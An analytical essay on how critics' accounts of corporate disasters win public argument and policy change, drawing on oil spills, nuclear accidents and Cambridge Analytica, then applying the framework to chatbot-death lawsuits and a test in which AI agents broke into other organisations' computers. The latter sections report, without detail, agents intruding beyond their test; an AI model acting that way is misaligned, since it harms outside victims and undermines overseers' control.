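Quinnipiac's September poll is relevant to the idea that talk of misuse makes people complacent. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. AI companies often describe the danger in similar terms to the first option, although respondents were probably thinking more of criminals and governments than of a teenager who ignored the terms of service. 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Most people who see misuse as the greater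 danger therefore still want AI companies to meet independent standards.

Americans are worried about AI, yet the federal government, including Congress, has done very little about it. This doesn't fit the critics' argument that governments fail to act because companies have calmed the public. The break-ins may not be what worries Americans most. Pew found that 71% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026), and a company can't ease that fear by explaining that a test had the wrong settings.

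## What lets the advocates' account prevail

After the Gulf spill, critics won most of the argument about BP's guilt but got few of the laws they wanted. Their account can therefore prevail in two ways, when people accept it or when governments act on it. Boin and 't Hart report that crises are neither necessary nor sufficient for reform, and cite a study that found disasters rarely change even disaster policy. They also think it is hard to predict whose frame will win, and that the result depends on the frame's quality, its fit with the circumstances, its promoters' skill and the audience. This is probably right, but it doesn't help much with prediction, because people tend to call a frame good once it has won.

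### Accepting blame or resisting it

Boin, 't Hart and McConnell studied 15 cases. They treat the struggle over blame as a game in which office-holders accept or resist blame, while critics keep attacking or relent.

| | Critics press | Critics relent |
|---|---|---|
| **Office-holders accept blame** | They probably suffer | They probably escape lightly |
| **Office-holders resist blame** | A long fight that either side may win | They escape |

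Eight of the 15 cases became long blame struggles, and office-holders simply accepted responsibility in only one. This may be because, in the game, resisting at least gives office-holders a chance if critics press anyway, while an admission gains them nothing if critics relent. A company also has reason to resist because victims can use its admission in court.

An early admission may persuade critics to relent, and a failed denial can hurt those who make it more than the original mistake did. On 11 March 2004, three days before a general election, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. The Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA and kept doing so as evidence accumulated against Islamist militants. The governing party, which had led in the polls, lost the election.

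The three political scientists suggest four factors that may decide how badly incumbents suffer: how the media treat the event, what kind of inquiry follows, the situation itself, and its timing. In Germany in August 2002, river floods gave Chancellor Gerhard Schröder a chance to look decisive a few weeks before an election, which he narrowly won. The crisis had an outside cause and came at a good time for him. The Spanish government lost even though its crisis also had an outside cause. A company doesn't face elections, but an accident may happen while it is waiting for a licence or a stock market listing.

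These factors are hypotheses, and the 15 cases can't test them because they are too few and weren't chosen for that purpose. Even if each factor were a simple yes or no, there would be 16 possible combinations.

### Who gets a hearing

The media factor is easier to study, because researchers can count stories. In *Noticias accidentales*, the Spanish translation of a 1975 American study, Molotch and Lester (1981) examined the news after a Union Oil well blew out off Santa Barbara, California, in January 1969. Their research assistants listed 598 events that the local daily had reported over two years. The sociologists then looked for a random 195 of them in 19 other newspapers, including the *New York Times* and a London paper.

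The other papers reported fewer than 8% of these events on average, and they were selective about whose:

| Who acted | Reports in the local paper | Reports in the 19 other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Oil companies and federal officials | 57 | 132 |
| Conservationists and local officials | 46 | 13 |

Critics collected 200,000 signatures, held a sit-in and demonstrated in boats. Newspapers outside the town ran five reports on such activities, all in California, and 69 on the companies' remedies and tougher federal rules. President Nixon made national news more reliably than anyone else in the sample. When he visited, he inspected a beach and wrongly judged it clean. Local officials were trying to tell people that oil was still leaking, which other coastal towns had more reason to know about than his visit.

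The sociologists Molotch and Lester attributed this to newsroom routine rather than conspiracy. Editors had put their reporters in Washington and New York, where officials and executives worked, and assumed that those people made the news. An accident briefly upsets this routine because nobody in power has planned for it, which can give critics an opening. Molotch and Lester argue that the powerful regain control of the story as the routine returns.

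Their figures support only part of that argument. Critics and local officials accounted for 3 of 53 reports outside the town in the first weeks and 3 of 18 in the final year, so their share rose, though the numbers are tiny. National interest in the whole subject collapsed. In the first weeks, the sample contains only one event in which local critics or officials acted, and by the time they had organised, most reporters had moved on. National papers barely covered the resumption of drilling or the $500 fines each company received.

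The oil got almost as much coverage as the president. Pictures of black beaches helped the critics even when nobody quoted them, and new laws followed. According to the UCSB Department of History's *Alagona in LA Times on Historical Background of Oil Spills*, offshore operators became liable for unlimited clean-up costs, and Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act. The spill was only one of the reasons for that act, but the critics won some changes without equal coverage.

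The political scientist Regina Lawrence found a similar opening for critics in American news about police violence. Reporters normally take their account of such incidents from the police, but some incidents, such as the beating of Rodney King, which a bystander filmed in 1991, let critics present the case as part of a pattern. Lawrence called this event-driven news, which *Gatekeeping, Indexing, and Live-Event News* defines as coverage of activities that are, at least at first, "spontaneous and not managed by officials". Campaigners can't easily produce such news themselves. *The Construction of News*, a study of American news about energy conservation, found that events influenced coverage most, with advocacy groups second and government advertisements last.

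### When attention turns into rules

Political scientists call a sudden event that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over a law on oil spill clean-ups. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and the two sides were already entrenched.

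The remedy advocates propose also matters. When the Exxon Valdez spill happened in 1989, Congress had been arguing over oil spill bills for years, so supporters could use the public's anger to pass one. After Three Mile Island, critics wanted a halt to new reactors, but even a sympathetic commission couldn't agree on that. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that some groups try to widen the issue after an event while others try to contain it, and that the results vary with the type of event and how well organised the groups are.

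In a later paper, Birkland called his original theory "at best incomplete" and said the effects of events were much more contingent than he had suggested. In *Policymaking in times of crisis*, Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont (2025) introduce 14 newer studies and similarly conclude that crises raise hopes of change but often produce "constrained, fragmented, or performative outcomes". In one of these studies, Casey and Maley argue that leaders who say nothing about a crisis imply that it is irrelevant or over. A company can therefore frame a disaster by saying nothing about it.

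### Seven conditions in five cases

The disasters in the earlier sections suggest seven things that might help the critics' account prevail:

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl, in 1986 | Deepwater Horizon | Cambridge Analytica | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings on record | Yes | Yes, but hidden | Yes, that evening | Yes | Yes |
| Leaked or compelled documents | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
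| Insiders who spoke | Under oath | No | Under oath | To the press | In court |
| Accused parties who contradicted one another | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Arbiter with compulsory powers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company known to have made false statements | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ready remedy | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| **Whose account of the cause won** | Mostly the critics' | The Soviet state's | The critics', against BP | Mostly the critics' | The critics' in inquiries, the executives' in the criminal courts |
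| **What changed** | Stricter rules, no halt | Reactors modified | Stricter rules, no major safety law | Fines, much the same business | Reactors idle for years, new regulator |

Cambridge Analytica is the only one of the five cases in which the story came from insiders. Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the firm, gave documents to reporters. Sandy Parakilas, who had dealt with developers' rule-breaking at Facebook in 2011 and 2012, told the *Guardian* that he had warned senior executives about it. Aleksandr Kogan, the psychologist whom Facebook blamed, said both companies were making him a scapegoat.

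At Chernobyl, by contrast, the Soviet designers had both a warning and a remedy, but no outsider could make them reveal the warning, so the operators took most of the blame until rival evidence appeared. This suggests that documents and a contest between well-informed parties matter more than the existence of a warning.

One contrasting case is weak evidence, though, and the conditions are hard to separate because they cause one another. For example, a court that can compel documents will usually find warnings in them. People who judge whether a condition held also know how the dispute ended, which may bias their judgment. The largest problem is that these disasters are all famous, and an accident may never become famous if the company's account wins completely. A fair test would need to include accidents that hardly anyone remembers.

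Each condition has also held in cases where the critics lost:

- **Warnings.** TEPCO's own calculations had predicted the flood, but the criminal courts still acquitted its executives.
- **Documents.** The Meltons' lawyer got General Motors' records on its ignition switch, but a confidential settlement kept them from other drivers.
- **Contradiction.** After the Gulf blowout, BP, Transocean and Halliburton exposed one another's mistakes. Their quarrel also kept attention on three companies and away from the regulator and the rest of the industry.
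- **Compulsory powers.** A court can't decide a case that the parties settle, which is why no civil court ever ruled on Union Carbide's saboteur at Bhopal.
- **False statements.** Metropolitan Edison lost its credibility in a day, but the industry's claim that Three Mile Island killed few people or none has held up. A company that has misled people may still be right about something else.
- **A ready remedy.** Senator Menendez had a bill to raise the limit on oil companies' liability within weeks of the blowout, and Congress didn't pass it.

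That last failure shows that Congress had a majority for the remedy in 1989 but lacked one in 2010. Facebook's critics did better in California, where campaigners were already collecting signatures for a privacy law when the Cambridge Analytica story broke. Facebook stopped funding the opposition within weeks, and the legislature passed a version of the law that June. Documents and rival witnesses seem to matter most for winning the argument about cause, but changing the rules also takes a specific proposal and enough votes.

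### The same conditions in the AI cases

By these standards, critics are better placed in the lawsuits over chatbot deaths than in the dispute over the agents that broke into other organisations' computers.

| Condition | Chatbot deaths | Agent break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings on record | OpenAI's 2024 report on GPT-4o; the messages that its systems allegedly flagged | OpenAI's alert of 27 June |
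| Documents | Chat logs, in the families' hands | Companies' own records |
| Insiders | Former staff writing in public | Mainly the companies' official reports |
| Contradiction among the accused | Little so far | Meta blamed Irregular, the testing firm |
| Arbiter with compulsory powers | Courts, with discovery | So far mostly voluntary reports and a senator's letter |
| False statements | Disputed | OpenAI's account of the agents' motive needed correcting |
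| Ready remedy | Barring minors from open-ended chats | Proposals for outside testing, not yet a law |

In most earlier disasters, victims had to sue or wait for an inquiry to see the crucial records. The Raine family had Adam's conversations with ChatGPT before they went to court. Unlike a reactor's pressure readings, chat logs can be understood without an expert, so they help these critics make their case to the public, as oil on the beaches did in Santa Barbara.

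The transcripts have limits as evidence. OpenAI has them too, and can quote the roughly 100 times that ChatGPT directed Adam to help. They also don't show what managers knew when they chose the design, and the claim of a design defect is much stronger if the managers knew. The families need discovery to get OpenAI's records of that.

Insiders can fill part of that gap. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law. Until May 2024, OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. California's SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic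 risks.

Insiders' statements since then vary a lot in usefulness. After Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health problems, Steven Adler, who had led product safety work there, wrote in the *New York Times* that the company should prove it. Because he challenged a specific claim, OpenAI could answer him with data. In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and wrote that it was repeating Facebook's mistakes. Her comparison gave critics a ready-made frame from an earlier scandal. The same week Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He may be right, but readers can't check his warning against any decision at Anthropic.

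An employee who can name the manager who ignored a particular alert contradicts the companies in a way that a general warning doesn't, since their own executives say that AI is dangerous. The Davis-Besse memo is still damaging decades later because it was dated and just as specific.

Insiders aren't neutral. Some leave after losing an argument, and others join a competitor or a campaign. Those who give up valuable shares to speak freely are more credible because, like TEPCO when it made its admission, they are acting against their own interest. But even they saw only part of the company, so their claims need supporting documents.

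Nobody outside OpenAI has published the documents that would explain why the test continued after 27 June. Some of the victims noticed nothing and so have few records of their own, and METR's investigators depended on what OpenAI gave them. If a regulator or court obtains the internal messages, critics can test their charge of negligence. Otherwise they will have to argue it from the company's own report.
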